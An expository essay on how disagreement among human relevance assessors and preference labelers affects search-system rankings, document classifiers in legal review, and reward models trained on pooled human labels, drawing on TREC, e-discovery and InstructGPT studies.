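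The unpaid students tended to judge whether a page matched the words of the query, while the paid students judged whether it would support the correct diagnosis. A page about dry skin might match the ringworm query without mentioning ringworm. On a scale from 0 to 2, the unpaid students gave average grades of about 0.5 to 0.6 to pages that averaged between 0.02 and 0.4 among the paid students. Pay may not explain the difference, since the unpaid students also had no training with the judging software and had to finish within a class.

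Palotti and colleagues also assigned grades at random as a control. Rankings from these random labels had a tau of 0.32 and 0.42 on two of the measures and 0.60 on mean average precision, although one might expect about zero. The unpaid medical students' labels reached only 0.64 on mean average precision. So a tau of 0.6 can provide almost no evidence that two judges see relevance in the same way.

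An older experiment suggests where some of this agreement comes from. Sanderson describes how Soboroff and colleagues picked documents at random from those that many systems had retrieved and simply called them relevant. The resulting ranking resembled TREC's official one fairly well, except that the best systems landed in the middle or near the bottom. Labels of this kind reward a system for returning what other systems return. That is enough to tell a broken system from an ordinary one, but it penalizes a system that finds good documents the others miss. (The same weakness may affect machine assessors, since Voorhees found that labels from a language model gave a tau of 0.88 while one system fell 74 places out of 129.)

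In 2010, Carterette and Soboroff added systematic errors to the labels of TREC's Million Query Track and found that these could have a large effect on the rankings. The track spread its labels over many topics (1,755 in one collection), so each topic had few labels and each wrong label probably mattered more. Having so many topics would have protected the rankings from random errors, but not from errors in the same direction.

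### A modern collection judged again

The collections in these experiments mostly had detailed topics and yes/no labels. Parry and colleagues tested whether rankings also survive a change of judge on the TREC Deep Learning collection of 2019, which has short queries and graded labels. Its 43 topics are queries that people typed into Bing, and its documents are passages from a set of 8.8 million. Assessors grade each passage as non-relevant, related, highly relevant or perfectly relevant.

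Parry and colleagues recruited eight academics who work on retrieval and assigned two to each topic. The academics judged every passage that the original assessor had graded "related" or higher, plus a sample of rejected ones, about 1,100 passages each. They had the original definitions of the grades but did not see the original labels. They were allowed to look up unfamiliar subjects with a search engine after a trial round showed how ambiguous some queries were. For example, "dog day afternoon meaning" could be about a phrase or the film of that name.

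| | With the original assessor | New judges only |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, four grades | 0.11 to 0.19 | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Kappa, two grades | 0.28 to 0.31 | 0.34 to 0.47 |
| Overlap, four grades | 0.11 to 0.19 | 0.42 to 0.63 |
| Overlap, two grades | 0.45 to 0.48 | 0.71 to 0.89 |

The overlap figures for four grades are not comparable with the 0.42 to 0.49 for pairs of assessors at TREC-4, though they are much lower. If one judge calls a passage "highly relevant" and the other calls it "perfectly relevant", they disagree on four grades, although both would have accepted it on a yes/no scale. Parry and colleagues also define overlap as the judgments in common divided by all judgments, which would count passages that both judges reject as agreement. The older measure leaves those passages out. Kappa is a safer guide. On two grades, kappa with the original assessor was about 0.3, compared with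 0.45 to 0.51 between assessors at TREC-4, so agreement was probably lower on the new collection.

The new judges agreed with each other more than with the original assessor. They may have understood the queries better, but they also shared a profession and working conditions. They often gave lower grades than the original assessor, turning "related" into "non-relevant" or "highly relevant" into "related". In 800 judgments of passages that the original assessor had rejected, they changed the grade 13% of the time, mostly to "related". In nine cases, a judge raised a rejected passage to "perfectly relevant". Some of these passages never named their subject. For the query "do goldfish grow", for instance, a passage might refer to the fish only as "it" or "they". Some judges accepted such passages because the context made the meaning clear, while others rejected them because they didn't make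 sense alone.

### Narratives written after the fact

Parry and colleagues also had each judge write the kind of narrative that the original queries lacked. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one judge imagined someone whose sibling has cerebral palsy and who wants to know how the speech disorder will affect them. The other judge rejected nearly everything, having imagined a medical reader who already knew the definitions and needed only the link between the two conditions. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.06 on this query. It was also very low (0.08) on "is cdg airport in main paris". Both judges wanted the distance or travel time from the airport to the city, but one counted passages about the cost of the journey as partly relevant, while the other required at least the airport's location in relation to Paris.

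Next, Parry and colleagues chose three queries on which agreement had been low, middling and high, and gave each half of the judges a different written narrative. If judges disagreed mainly because they guessed differently about the searcher's purpose, a fixed narrative should have brought agreement on the three queries to about the same level. But kappa within the two groups was 24% and 46% higher on the middling query than on the low one. From the middling query to the high one, it fell by 8% in one group and rose by 19% in the other. Parry and colleagues conclude that the biggest cause of disagreement is ambiguity in the query's wording, whatever narrative accompanies it. Three queries are very few for that conclusion, and these figures compare different queries, not the same query with and without a narrative. Still, the result fits Webber's experiment, in which five pages of guidelines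 made no significant difference.

### Which systems lost their places

The official measure for this collection is normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results (nDCG@10). Each passage contributes its grade, from 0 to 3, divided by log₂(rank + 1), so a passage in first place contributes its full grade, one in second place 63% of it and one in third place half. The score is the total for the ten results divided by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1. For example, if a topic has only two relevant passages, with official grades of 3 and 2, the best order totals 3 + 2 × 0.63 = 4.26. A system that puts them the other way round totals 2 + 3 × 0.63 = 3.89 and scores 3.89 / 4.26 = 0.91.

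Scored this way, the systems mostly kept their order. Parry and colleagues report an average tau of 0.879 between the official ranking and rankings based on the new judges alone. The average was 0.897 when samples also included the original assessor's labels, which bring the rankings closer together. The first figure means about 6% of pairs of systems changed order, roughly twice the share at TREC-4, and is slightly below Voorhees's threshold of 0.9.

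Systems that match keywords hardly changed rank. The systems that changed most use large language models to reorder search results, or were trained to imitate systems that do. Some of them swapped ranks with other neural systems under many of the sampled label sets, even where their average scores were clearly different. One system that used GPT-4o to reorder keyword results dropped significantly in rank. GPT-4o's rank was more stable when it reordered results from a neural search engine, and RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on a larger model's rankings, often moved up.

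Parry and colleagues suspect that researchers have fitted newer systems to the original assessors' opinions. This can happen even if nobody trains on the test labels, because researchers try many designs, publish those that score well on the 2019 collection, and use the winners to train the next systems. Each round therefore favors designs that happen to suit the original assessors. The hypothesis is plausible, but the drop in rank is weak evidence for it. Parry and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's trouble with keyword results mainly to its sensitivity to the order of the list it receives, and RankZephyr's training was designed to reduce that sensitivity. RankZephyr also learned from a large model, yet it often rose in the rankings.

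### The human ceiling

When judges disagree, even a person who finds exactly the documents they consider relevant will score imperfectly against someone else's labels. Suppose two assessors each accept 100 documents, with 65 in common. Graded against the other's labels, each has 65% recall and 65% precision. Their overlap, the number of shared documents divided by the number that either accepted, is 65/135, or 0.48, which is near the top of the range at TREC-4. This arithmetic underlies Voorhees's often repeated remark that 65% recall and 65% precision is a "practical upper bound on retrieval performance", because people agree with one another only to that extent.

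Cormack and Grossman cite reports of recall and precision well above this bound from systems that use relevance feedback, in which the official assessor labels some documents and the system uses those labels to find more. The secondary assessors had only the written topic to work from. A system with feedback can learn how a particular assessor reads the topic, including any readings that the written topic doesn't support. Its higher score shows that it predicts the official labels better than another person does. That is more impressive if the assessor is the person who wants the documents than if the assessor is standing in for the public.

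Parry and colleagues measured the equivalent ceiling for the 2019 collection by treating the new judges as if they were search systems. They sorted the passages by the new judges' grades and scored the resulting lists against the official labels. The lists scored an nDCG@10 of 0.81 using the average of the two judges' grades, 0.79 using the higher grade, and 0.76 using the lower. The best systems, given a good first list to reorder, scored 0.78 to 0.80. The margins of error were 0.05 or more, too large to tell whether the best systems and the judges differed. However, the judges had clearly higher recall, as their first 100 results contained 86% of the relevant passages among those with labels, compared with less than 70% for the systems.

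Small leads are hard to trust close to the ceiling. With 43 topics and the random shifts assumed earlier, changing the judge would reverse a lead of 0.02 about one time in ten, and a lead of 0.01 about one time in four. Parry and colleagues suggest that any score above 0.81 may come from overfitting to the official labels, and Voorhees warns researchers not to mistake measurement error for superhuman performance.

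But a system can legitimately score above 0.81. The average of two judges' grades scored higher than either the stricter or the more lenient grade, and the average of ten might score higher still because more of their slips would cancel out. Training a model on many people's labels can average out slips in the same way, as Goldberg's formulas did when they outperformed the psychologists they were modeled on. A system that scores 0.85 may therefore be better than two academics at estimating what most readers would want, or it may have learned the original assessors' quirks. Scoring it against new labels from other judges would help show which, because its lead over other systems should shrink if it has learned quirks.

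### The labels behind a stable ranking

These experiments justify using one assessor per topic to compare search systems, provided there are enough topics, the differences between systems are not tiny and the assessor's habits don't favor one kind of system. They give much less support for training a model on the same labels. In a ranking, an assessor's habit of accepting articles about import tariffs affects one topic out of 50 and may help all the systems equally. But if someone trains a classifier on that assessor's labels, as researchers later did with those of TREC-4's secondary assessors, it could accept such articles every time.

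Each time a reward model compares two replies, it is also like a system evaluated on a single topic. A user who asks about necklaces gets the reply that scores highest for that request, and if the scores are wrong there, accurate scores on thousands of other requests don't help. The difference between average accuracy and accuracy on a single request matters more when developers train a chatbot to maximize the score.

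The retrieval results do apply to one task in preference learning, comparing finished reward models on a large set of labeled test comparisons. If the labelers' habits favor none of the models, averaging over many comparisons should preserve the ranking, even if a second group of labelers would reverse many of the individual labels. But if one model was trained on labels from the same group that labeled the test set, its score is higher partly because it learned their habits, and a larger test set would only make its undeserved lead more certain. Test labels from people who had no part in the training data would remove that advantage.

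Search engines can also handle disagreement by returning results that suit different readings of a topic. Chen and Karger treated the different labels from TREC-4 and TREC-6 as two valid readings of each topic, and tested a search system designed to return varied results. Sanderson reports that this variety helped the system retrieve more documents that satisfied at least one of the assessors. A page of ten results can include both a tariff article and an article about dyeing, but a reward model that gives each reply a single score can't show that each of two replies is the best one for somebody.

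## Document classifiers trained on one judge and tested on another

In a large lawsuit, lawyers don't have time to read every email. They label some as relevant or not, and a program called a classifier learns from those labels to find other relevant emails. Lawyers call this predictive coding or technology-assisted review. Junior lawyers often do the labeling because they cost less than the senior lawyer who decides what counts as relevant. The classifier is then trained on one person's labels but judged by another person's standard, much like a reward model trained on labels from contract workers.

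Webber and Pickens (2013), in *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, measured how much worse classifiers do when they are trained on one assessor's labels and tested on another's. They used the TREC-4 labels, which come from one primary and two secondary assessors per topic. They trained some classifiers on the primary assessor's labels and others on a secondary assessor's, then tested them all on the primary assessor's labels. The classifiers trained on secondary assessors made significantly worse yes/no decisions about relevance. The loss was smaller when they only had to rank documents from most to least likely to be relevant. On average, a reader had to go 25% deeper in their rankings to find as many relevant documents as with classifiers trained on the primary assessor.

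Some of that loss probably comes from secondary assessors misreading topics or making careless mistakes. But the comparison also favors classifiers trained on the primary assessor's labels, because the test labels reflect the same assessor's personal habits.

### Why a ranking can survive when a threshold does not

A classifier of this kind estimates the probability that its trainer would accept a document. To make yes/no decisions it also needs a cutoff, such as 50%, while a ranking needs only the order of the probabilities. Suppose judge A, who has authority over topic 200, accepts articles about mill closures and new dyeing methods but rejects those about tariffs and fashion shows. Three possible trainers accept these shares of each kind:

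| Kind of article | Judge A | Hurried trainer | Strict trainer | Trainer who counts tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill closures | Relevant | 80% | 45% | 95% |
| New dyeing methods | Relevant | 75% | 30% | 60% |
| Import tariffs | Not relevant | 25% | 5% | 90% |
| Fashion shows | Not relevant | 20% | 1% | 2% |

With enough labels, a classifier learns these percentages. The hurried trainer does no harm, because every relevant kind of article is above 50% and every irrelevant kind is below it. The strict trainer's classifier rejects everything but still ranks all the relevant articles above all the irrelevant ones. The last trainer's classifier wrongly accepts tariff articles and ranks them above articles about dyeing. If there are 120 articles on mill closures, 80 on dyeing and 50 on tariffs, a reader who wants every relevant article has to read the top 250 instead of the top 200, or 25%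 more.

A few labels from A would be enough to fix the strict trainer's classifier, because they would show that its cutoff should be nearer 20%. The last classifier ranks the articles in the wrong order, so changing its cutoff would not fix it.

Preference labels avoid the problem of strictness, since a labeler who has to pick one of two replies cannot reject both. The result for rankings is therefore the better guide to preference learning. But someone who asks a chatbot a question usually sees only one reply, so they can't read on past a bad one as a lawyer can read on past the tariff articles.

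### Garbage in, garbage out?

Many lawyers expect much worse damage from bad training labels. Losey (2013), in *Less Is More*, a series of blog posts by a lawyer who runs such searches, argues that a single expert in the subject should train the classifier, because the rule is "garbage in, garbage out". Losey thinks adding reviewers who don't know the subject doesn't help, because they may all miss the same evidence.

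Losey also reports Webber's different view that documents a trainer wrongly accepts often share much of their vocabulary with the relevant ones. Accepting them dilutes what the classifier learns about relevant words, but those words can still carry enough weight to rank documents well. Webber expected serious harm if relevant documents used specialized terms that the trainer didn't recognize, if the trainer had a systematically wrong idea of relevance, or if the trainer rejected so many relevant documents that their vocabulary stopped predicting relevance. Webber called these cases somewhat speculative. They match the table, because a ranking fails when the trainer accepts some irrelevant kind of document more often than some relevant kind.

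Pickens tried a more extreme test, described by Losey on the e-Discovery Team blog. He trained a classifier on TREC labels that had been overturned on appeal, and concluded that wrong labels could still lead to the right documents. Losey replied that these were close calls on which lawyers disagreed. Grossman and Cormack's review of appeals from 2009 suggests otherwise, since they found that nearly 90% of the overturned labels they reread were clear mistakes. But even a document that is clearly mislabeled as relevant can contain words that help a classifier. For example, an advertisement for a paper shredder plainly falls outside a request about destroying evidence, but it could still teach a classifier to look for "shredding".

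In a comment under one of Losey's posts, Cormack cited three papers on training errors in predictive coding and summed up the errors' effect as "not much". Webber commented that even a 25% deeper search could be worth it if the trainers were cheap. Suppose a search needs 1,000 training labels, which cost $5 each from a senior lawyer or $1 each from a junior one, and reading each document in the ranking costs $1. Using the junior lawyer saves $4,000 on labels. If the junior lawyer's ranking requires reading 25% more documents, it still costs less overall as long as the senior lawyer's ranking would require reading fewer than 16,000.

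### A classifier and its trainer against a third judge

Cormack and Grossman used the same TREC-4 labels to test whether a person working with a classifier could do better than the person alone. They simulated 98 searches of a collection of 567,528 documents, one for each of 49 topics with each of the two secondary assessors as the trainer. The system began with a query and showed documents to the assessor, whose existing labels stood in for live answers. After each batch of labels, it revised its ranking and chose more documents. It continued well past the "knee", the point where new relevant documents became much rarer. They scored the results against the primary assessor's labels.

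They compared four ways of deciding which documents to return:

| Strategy | Documents returned | Recall | Precision | Documents judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | All that the trainer accepts, without a system | 0.57 | 0.69 | 567,528 |
| System | All that the system showed the trainer | 0.94 | 0.06 | 22,911 |
| User | Those shown by the system that the trainer accepts | 0.55 | 0.81 | 22,911 |
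| Adjudicated | As above, but the other secondary assessor settles disagreements between trainer and system | 0.64 | 0.82 | 23,662 |

The last strategy is scored as if the system accepted every document before the knee and rejected every document after it. It achieves higher recall and precision than manual review, but it uses a second person as well as a classifier.

For a hypothetical topic with 100 relevant documents, the averages mean that the trainer working alone returns 57 relevant documents and 26 irrelevant ones. If the trainer can return only documents that the system has shown, the counts fall to 55 and 13, so the system removes half of the trainer's wrong choices and loses only two right ones. When the other assessor settles the disagreements, the counts become 64 and 14. The system therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain in precision, while recall improves only with the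 second assessor's decisions.

The second assessor judges only about 750 documents per search, all chosen because the trainer and the system disagreed. Having the same assessor recheck 750 documents picked some other way would show how much this choice matters. Returning everything either assessor accepted would also give higher recall than using one assessor alone, though probably with lower precision.

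The system also found most of the relevant documents that its trainer rejects. It showed the trainer 94 of the 100 relevant documents: 55 of the 57 that the trainer accepts (about 96%) and 39 of the 43 that the trainer rejects (about 91%). A classifier that had fully adopted the trainer's idea of relevance should have missed more of the documents the trainer rejects. This is a lenient test, though, because the system also showed the trainer a great many irrelevant documents.

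Topic 239 is a more striking example. One secondary assessor found only 34% of the relevant documents, with a precision of 0.88, and the other found 59%, with a precision of 0.94. Cormack and Grossman plotted the system's recall against the number of documents reviewed, and the curves for the two assessors were remarkably similar. The first assessor, who rejected two thirds of the relevant documents but accepted few irrelevant ones, is like the strict trainer in the earlier table. Such labels are a poor guide to where the cutoff should be, but a system trained on them still ranks the documents in roughly the right order.

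Cormack and Grossman conclude that inferior feedback hardly affects the system and that their results do not support "garbage in, garbage out". But both trainers were precise on topic 239, and a trainer who accepted many irrelevant documents of the same kind would have been a harder test. Both searches also addressed the same written topic, so some of the similarity may come from the initial query.

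Cormack and Grossman's conclusion is compatible with the 25% loss that Webber and Pickens found. They avoided training the system on the primary assessor's labels, because using one person's labels for both training and testing could inflate the results. Their table therefore doesn't show what the best available trainer would have achieved. Their system also kept going until it had found nearly all the relevant documents, so a ranking that requires 25% more reading would have time to catch up.

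The simulation treats each assessor's labels as fixed, but real labels depend on what else the assessor has read. Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, found that people judged documents relevant 54% of the time when the system selected them at random or because they were hard to classify, and 42% of the time when it selected those most likely to be relevant. A trainer who reviewed mostly relevant documents might therefore become stricter than the stored labels suggest.

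### When the test labels are the problem

A classifier can also look bad because the person who labeled the test documents made mistakes. In the 2009 lawsuit simulation, the best systems on four requests appeared to find less than 20% of the relevant documents before the appeals. After the topic authorities corrected the labels, the estimate rose to about 80%.

Cormack and Grossman explain that ordinary error rates can produce such a jump when relevant documents are rare. Suppose a collection has 1,500 relevant documents and 700,000 irrelevant ones, and a system finds 1,200 of the relevant documents, a recall of 80%. A reviewer accepts 70% of the relevant documents and wrongly accepts 0.5% of the irrelevant ones, and so labels 1,050 + 3,500 = 4,550 documents "relevant". The system has found 840 of the 1,050 but hardly any of the other 3,500, so its recall appears to be 18%.

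In this example, the reviewer's slips are random and still make a good system look terrible. Webber and others, however, attributed the jump in 2009 to bias among the reviewers. The difference matters for training because a classifier could average out random slips but would learn a bias. In either case, a system that disagrees with a reviewer may have found a relevant document that the reviewer missed, as Grossman's website concludes from the work. Cormack and Grossman discovered this by having people recheck such disagreements.

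Preference tests are less vulnerable to this effect because they have no large pool of irrelevant items. If labelers choose the wrong reply in a random 10% of test comparisons, a perfect reward model still scores 90%.

### One archivist at three different times

Cormack and Grossman's other experiment used the judgments of Roger Christman, the senior state records archivist at the Library of Virginia. He had reviewed 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration to decide which ones to make public. He first identified emails subject to a legal hold about the Virginia Tech shooting. He then divided the rest into archival records and other emails, and divided the archival records into restricted and open ones.

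At least two years later, Christman judged a sample of 2,798 of the emails again without seeing his earlier decisions. About two months after that, he reviewed the 901 emails on which his two judgments differed. Cormack and Grossman trained their system on his original labels and used his second judgments to settle disagreements between him and the system. They then scored the result against an answer key that used his first two judgments where they agreed and his third where they didn't.

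| Task | Original review: recall / precision | With the system: recall / precision | Emails reviewed, originally | Emails reviewed, with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hold | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 401,960 | 40,522 |
| Archival records | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 381,819 | 332,410 |
| Restricted records | 0.98 / 0.75 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 146,594 | 38,048 |

Precision rose by about five percentage points on every task, while average recall fell slightly. The paper's text puts all the differences at 0.5% or less, which does not fit these figures. The system saved a great deal of reading on the legal hold but only 13% on archival records.

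Some of the gain in precision may come from Christman becoming stricter. When his first two judgments of an email conflicted, he tended to side with the negative one in the third round, so a method that dropped doubtful emails would score well. The answer key is also not independent of the labels the system used. His original judgments trained the system, his second judgments supplied its corrections, and both helped determine the key.

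For the question of what the system learned, its overlap with each set of judgments is more useful:

| Overlap between | Legal hold | Archival records | Restricted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christman's original and second judgments | 80.6% | 60.2% | 64.2% |
| System and original judgments (used for training) | 79.1% | 70.2% | 67.9% |
| System and second judgments | 79.9% | 62.1% | 55.8% |

The system should have matched both sets of Christman's labels about equally well if it had learned only what stayed constant in his thinking and he had been equally careful both times. It did so on the legal hold task, but it matched its training labels better than his later ones by 8 points on archival records and 12 points on restricted records. Those gaps are evidence that the system also learned some particulars of the judgments used for training.

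On both tasks, the system also matched Christman's original judgments better than his own later judgments did. Simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) show that a model can agree with a judge more than other judges do. The result would also be expected if the system had learned a way of judging that Christman used at the time and later dropped. On restricted records, his original judgments predicted the later ones better than the system did (64.2% against 55.8%), so he evidently applied something in both reviews that the system had failed to learn.

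The trace has other possible explanations. Christman may have made more slips when he judged the sample, which would lower the overlap between those judgments and any classifier's. Cormack and Grossman had also filled much of the sample with emails on which he and the system disagreed, so it was unusually difficult to judge. The cutoff between the system's acceptances and rejections may also matter. The system ranked emails before receiving his labels for them, but it set the cutoff at a knee that depends on how many relevant emails he had found the first time. If he later became stricter or more lenient, the cutoff would fit his original labels better, even if the ranking fit both sets of labels equally well.

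Training a second system on Christman's later judgments would help to separate these explanations, because each system should then match the judgments it was trained on. But 2,798 emails across three tasks are far fewer than the original system learned from. All the labels also come from one person, so if Christman misunderstood Virginia's rules on restricted records throughout, the mistake would appear in the training labels, the corrections and the answer key, and neither system's results would reveal it.

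### Seven annotators and no official answer

*Relation between Agreement Measures on Human Labeling and Machine Learning Performance* (Passonneau, Lippincott and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which nobody had authority over the labels. The goal was to help people search for pictures of artworks using the text of art history books. Annotators read paragraphs about works such as a Sumerian statue of a ram and decided the main purpose of each paragraph, for example to describe the object, explain how the artist made it, or place it in its historical context.

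Seven annotators each labeled the same 24 paragraphs. Their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24. Alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Passonneau and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on 100 other paragraphs, all labeled by one annotator, D. They tested the classifiers on the 24 paragraphs, using each of the other six annotators' labels in turn. The test set also included six paragraphs from an earlier trial. In another version, they pooled all 130 paragraphs, then repeatedly trained on nine tenths and tested on the rest.

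The classifiers did best on the category that annotators agreed about most. In the first version, classifiers that used only the words in each paragraph scored an average of 0.71 for historical context, where annotator agreement was 0.39. They scored 0.57 and 0.59 for the other two categories, where agreement was about 0.2. The correlation between agreement and score is 0.98, but with only three categories, unrelated numbers would give a correlation that high about 6% of the time.

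How much an annotator agreed with the others did not predict how well the classifiers did on that annotator's labels. Across 18 combinations of category, type of text feature and test method, the correlations ranged from −0.87 to 0.71, and half were negative. The classifiers often scored lowest on the labels of Annotator A, who agreed with the others most, and sometimes scored highest on those of Annotator E, who agreed with them least.

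This fits the theory, because a judge with an unusual but simple rule can be easier to predict than one whose judgments most people share. If E had called every paragraph that contained a date "historical context", a classifier could easily learn the rule. But the experiment is too small to establish much. Each correlation covers only six annotators, so the experiment could miss even a fairly strong relationship, and changing the annotator changed the labels of only 24 paragraphs. In the first version, the classifiers learned only from D's labels, and D's average agreement with the others was the second lowest of the seven. The classifiers' scores may therefore depend on whose labels resembled D's.

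Passonneau and colleagues advise developers to train on a range of annotators and to aim for models that accommodate human variation. They also warn that the level of agreement does not determine whether one annotator's labels are good training data.

### A separate classifier for each assessor

In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) take almost the opposite approach and try to reproduce one assessor's judgments as closely as possible, so that they can fill in missing judgments in old test collections. Counting unjudged documents as irrelevant penalizes a new search system for finding documents that older systems missed. A classifier that imitates the original assessor could label the unjudged documents instead.

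Gienapp and colleagues started with models that already ranked documents for any query, such as monoT5, and trained a separate copy for each topic. They used 47 topics from a TREC news collection, with an average of about 183 relevant and 1,350 irrelevant documents each. One assessor normally judged a whole topic, so each classifier normally learned from one person. It was trained on 80% of the topic's labels and tested on the remaining 20%.

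All three types of model had an average F1 above 0.88. F1 combines recall and precision into one number that is high only if both are high. For example, a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.81 give an F1 of 0.88. Gienapp and colleagues also tried a method that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters for each topic. Recall stayed about the same, but precision fell by 0.05 to 0.1.

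Fewer labels often worked too. Using the less demanding method with monoT5, Gienapp and colleagues trained classifiers on 64, 128, 192 or 256 labels per topic and found only small gains beyond 128. Classifiers trained on 128 labels also made comparisons between search systems more reliable than counting unjudged documents as irrelevant did. The classifiers did better on two web collections than on the news collection, where average precision was only 0.7 to 0.75. MonoT5 had already been trained to rank passages from the same source as the web collections, so it had less to learn from the assessor on those collections.

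On one of the web collections, the classifiers' labels agreed with the official ones at an alpha of 0.81 to 0.88. Large language models given only instructions, sometimes with a few examples, reached 0.32 to 0.58. The classifiers' agreement may be overstated, because Gienapp and colleagues calculated it on the complete set of labels, including some the classifiers had trained on. The language models marked many more documents as relevant than the assessors did, but their labels still put the search systems in a similar order, so here too a poorly placed threshold left the ranking largely intact.

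Gienapp and colleagues say that their classifiers preserve each assessor's own perspective. High scores on the assessor's remaining labels do not establish this, because a classifier could get them by learning what any competent reader would consider relevant. Each topic has only one assessor, so the assessor's influence on the labels can't be separated from the topic's. A classifier that rejects articles about tariffs may have learned one person's unusual view of topic 200 or just what the topic means.

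A second judge for the same topics would make it possible to tell, because researchers could train one classifier on each assessor and test both against both. These invented F1 scores show two possible results for assessors A and B:

| | Personal readings: tested on A | Personal readings: tested on B | Shared reading, B careless: tested on A | Shared reading, B careless: tested on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
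| Trained on A | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Trained on B | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The classifier trained and tested on A scores 0.88 in both cases, so we need another result to tell the cases apart. The classifier trained on B scores higher on B's labels in the first case and on A's labels in the second.

Suitable labels for this experiment already exist. Parry and colleagues had new judges relabel the 2019 collection, one of the web collections that Gienapp and colleagues used. This produced roughly 100 labels per judge per topic, slightly fewer than the number at which the gains from more labels became small. Some of those labels would also be needed for testing, so researchers would probably have to average over many topics to see a difference. In TREC-4, each secondary assessor labeled up to 400 documents per topic, enough to train and test a classifier for each assessor.

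## Reward models trained on labelers who disagree

Swapping two judges between training and testing requires many labels from each, and most people who label preference data supply only a few. OpenAI's researchers used a test that needs fewer labels per person, in which they trained a reward model on most of the labelers and tested it on the rest. OpenAI's earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had warned that when the same labelers train and test a model, good results show only that the model fits their judgments, including their quirks. In that project, the researchers and the hired labelers each picked the best of four texts, and their choices matched only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

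### Labelers left out of training

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups. They trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating the test group. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the others. The margins of error are 0.4 and 0.9 points, so the gap is probably real. It roughly measures how much the models gained from habits that some labelers had and others lacked.

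A habit all the labelers shared would not show up in this gap. The 40 or so contractors had all done well on the same screening test, followed the same detailed instructions and asked questions in a shared chat room. If the whole group overvalued numbered lists, the models would have learned to overvalue them too, and their accuracy on the fifth group would not have dropped.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired labelers who hadn't taken the screening test and labeled no training data. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, an older model, about as often as the training labelers did. But GPT-3 failed to follow instructions much more often than InstructGPT did, so people with quite different tastes could still prefer InstructGPT.

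It is also unclear how close 72.4% is to the best possible score. The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and their disagreements, like those in the repeat judgments, could be either slips or guesses. The best possible model would match about 84% of their labels if they share one view and slip at random, but only about 73% if they guess whenever they have no preference.

Figures from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project on summaries of Reddit posts, help distinguish between these explanations, at least for summaries. Single labelers matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers matched them 77% of the time. The majority would match the researchers at a similar rate, 78%, if each person, including the researchers, departed from a common answer on a random 17% of comparisons. These departures could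 be slips or personal tastes, because a vote averages out both. Voting would help little if people were guessing between equally good summaries, or if the labelers shared a habit that the researchers lacked.

### Annotators who write the text

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found much larger gaps in three language-understanding datasets. They trained a model on examples from most annotators, tested it on examples from five others, and compared its accuracy with that from a random split of the same size. They repeated this for five groups of annotators in each dataset. In a separate experiment, they gave the model each annotator's identity along with the example.

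| Dataset | Annotators | Accuracy without annotator IDs | Accuracy with IDs | Change on unseen annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23 to −12 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −10 to +7 points |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −5 to +3 points |

Geva and colleagues tested whether models do worse on new annotators' questions because those questions are harder. They took one prolific annotator at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples from the test set into the training set. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the person's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. The gain would have been smaller if the questions had been hard for everyone, so the model must have been learning how that person writes. On MNLI, which has far more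 annotators and examples, the change was small.

These annotators wrote both the questions and the wrong answers. If an annotator tends to phrase wrong answers in a particular way, the model can use that phrasing to spot them without knowing the science. Preference labelers usually choose between replies that a chatbot wrote, so their own phrasing doesn't appear in the replies. This may be why the gap was so much smaller for InstructGPT.

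Labelers can leave traces of themselves in the prompts. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own messages to the chatbot, and InstructGPT's labelers wrote some of their prompts. A large model could learn that people who write in a certain way prefer lists, but that pattern would be useless or misleading for new users. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for training and testing, which would reveal the problem.

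### Tests with more varied labelers

PRISM, the international collection of chatbot ratings, has about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, which makes it a harder test than labels from 40 screened contractors. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) each split PRISM's participants at random, trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on one half's pooled labels, and tested it on new comparisons from both halves. Both papers were mainly about personalized models and used the pooled model only as a baseline. Both also used the Reddit summaries, with 20 workers in each half.

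| Data | Researchers | Labelers in the training data | Unseen labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.3% | 64.2% |
| Reddit, 100 labels per worker | Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Reddit, 100 labels per worker | Cai and colleagues | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Reddit, 150 labels per worker | Bose and colleagues | 63.2% | 64.3% |
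| Reddit, 150 labels per worker | Cai and colleagues | 68.1% | 68.2% |

Only one of the six rows has a gap like InstructGPT's, and Cai and colleagues did not find that gap on the same dataset. A pooled model therefore seems to learn little about particular people. It could hardly learn more on PRISM, where it had only about four training examples from each participant.

Random splits, however, have the same weakness as OpenAI's test. The labelers in both halves of PRISM come from the same mix of countries and used the same website, so the test doesn't penalize a model for learning a habit common to the whole pool. Leaving out everyone from one country would be a harder test, because those people might share tastes that the training labelers lack.

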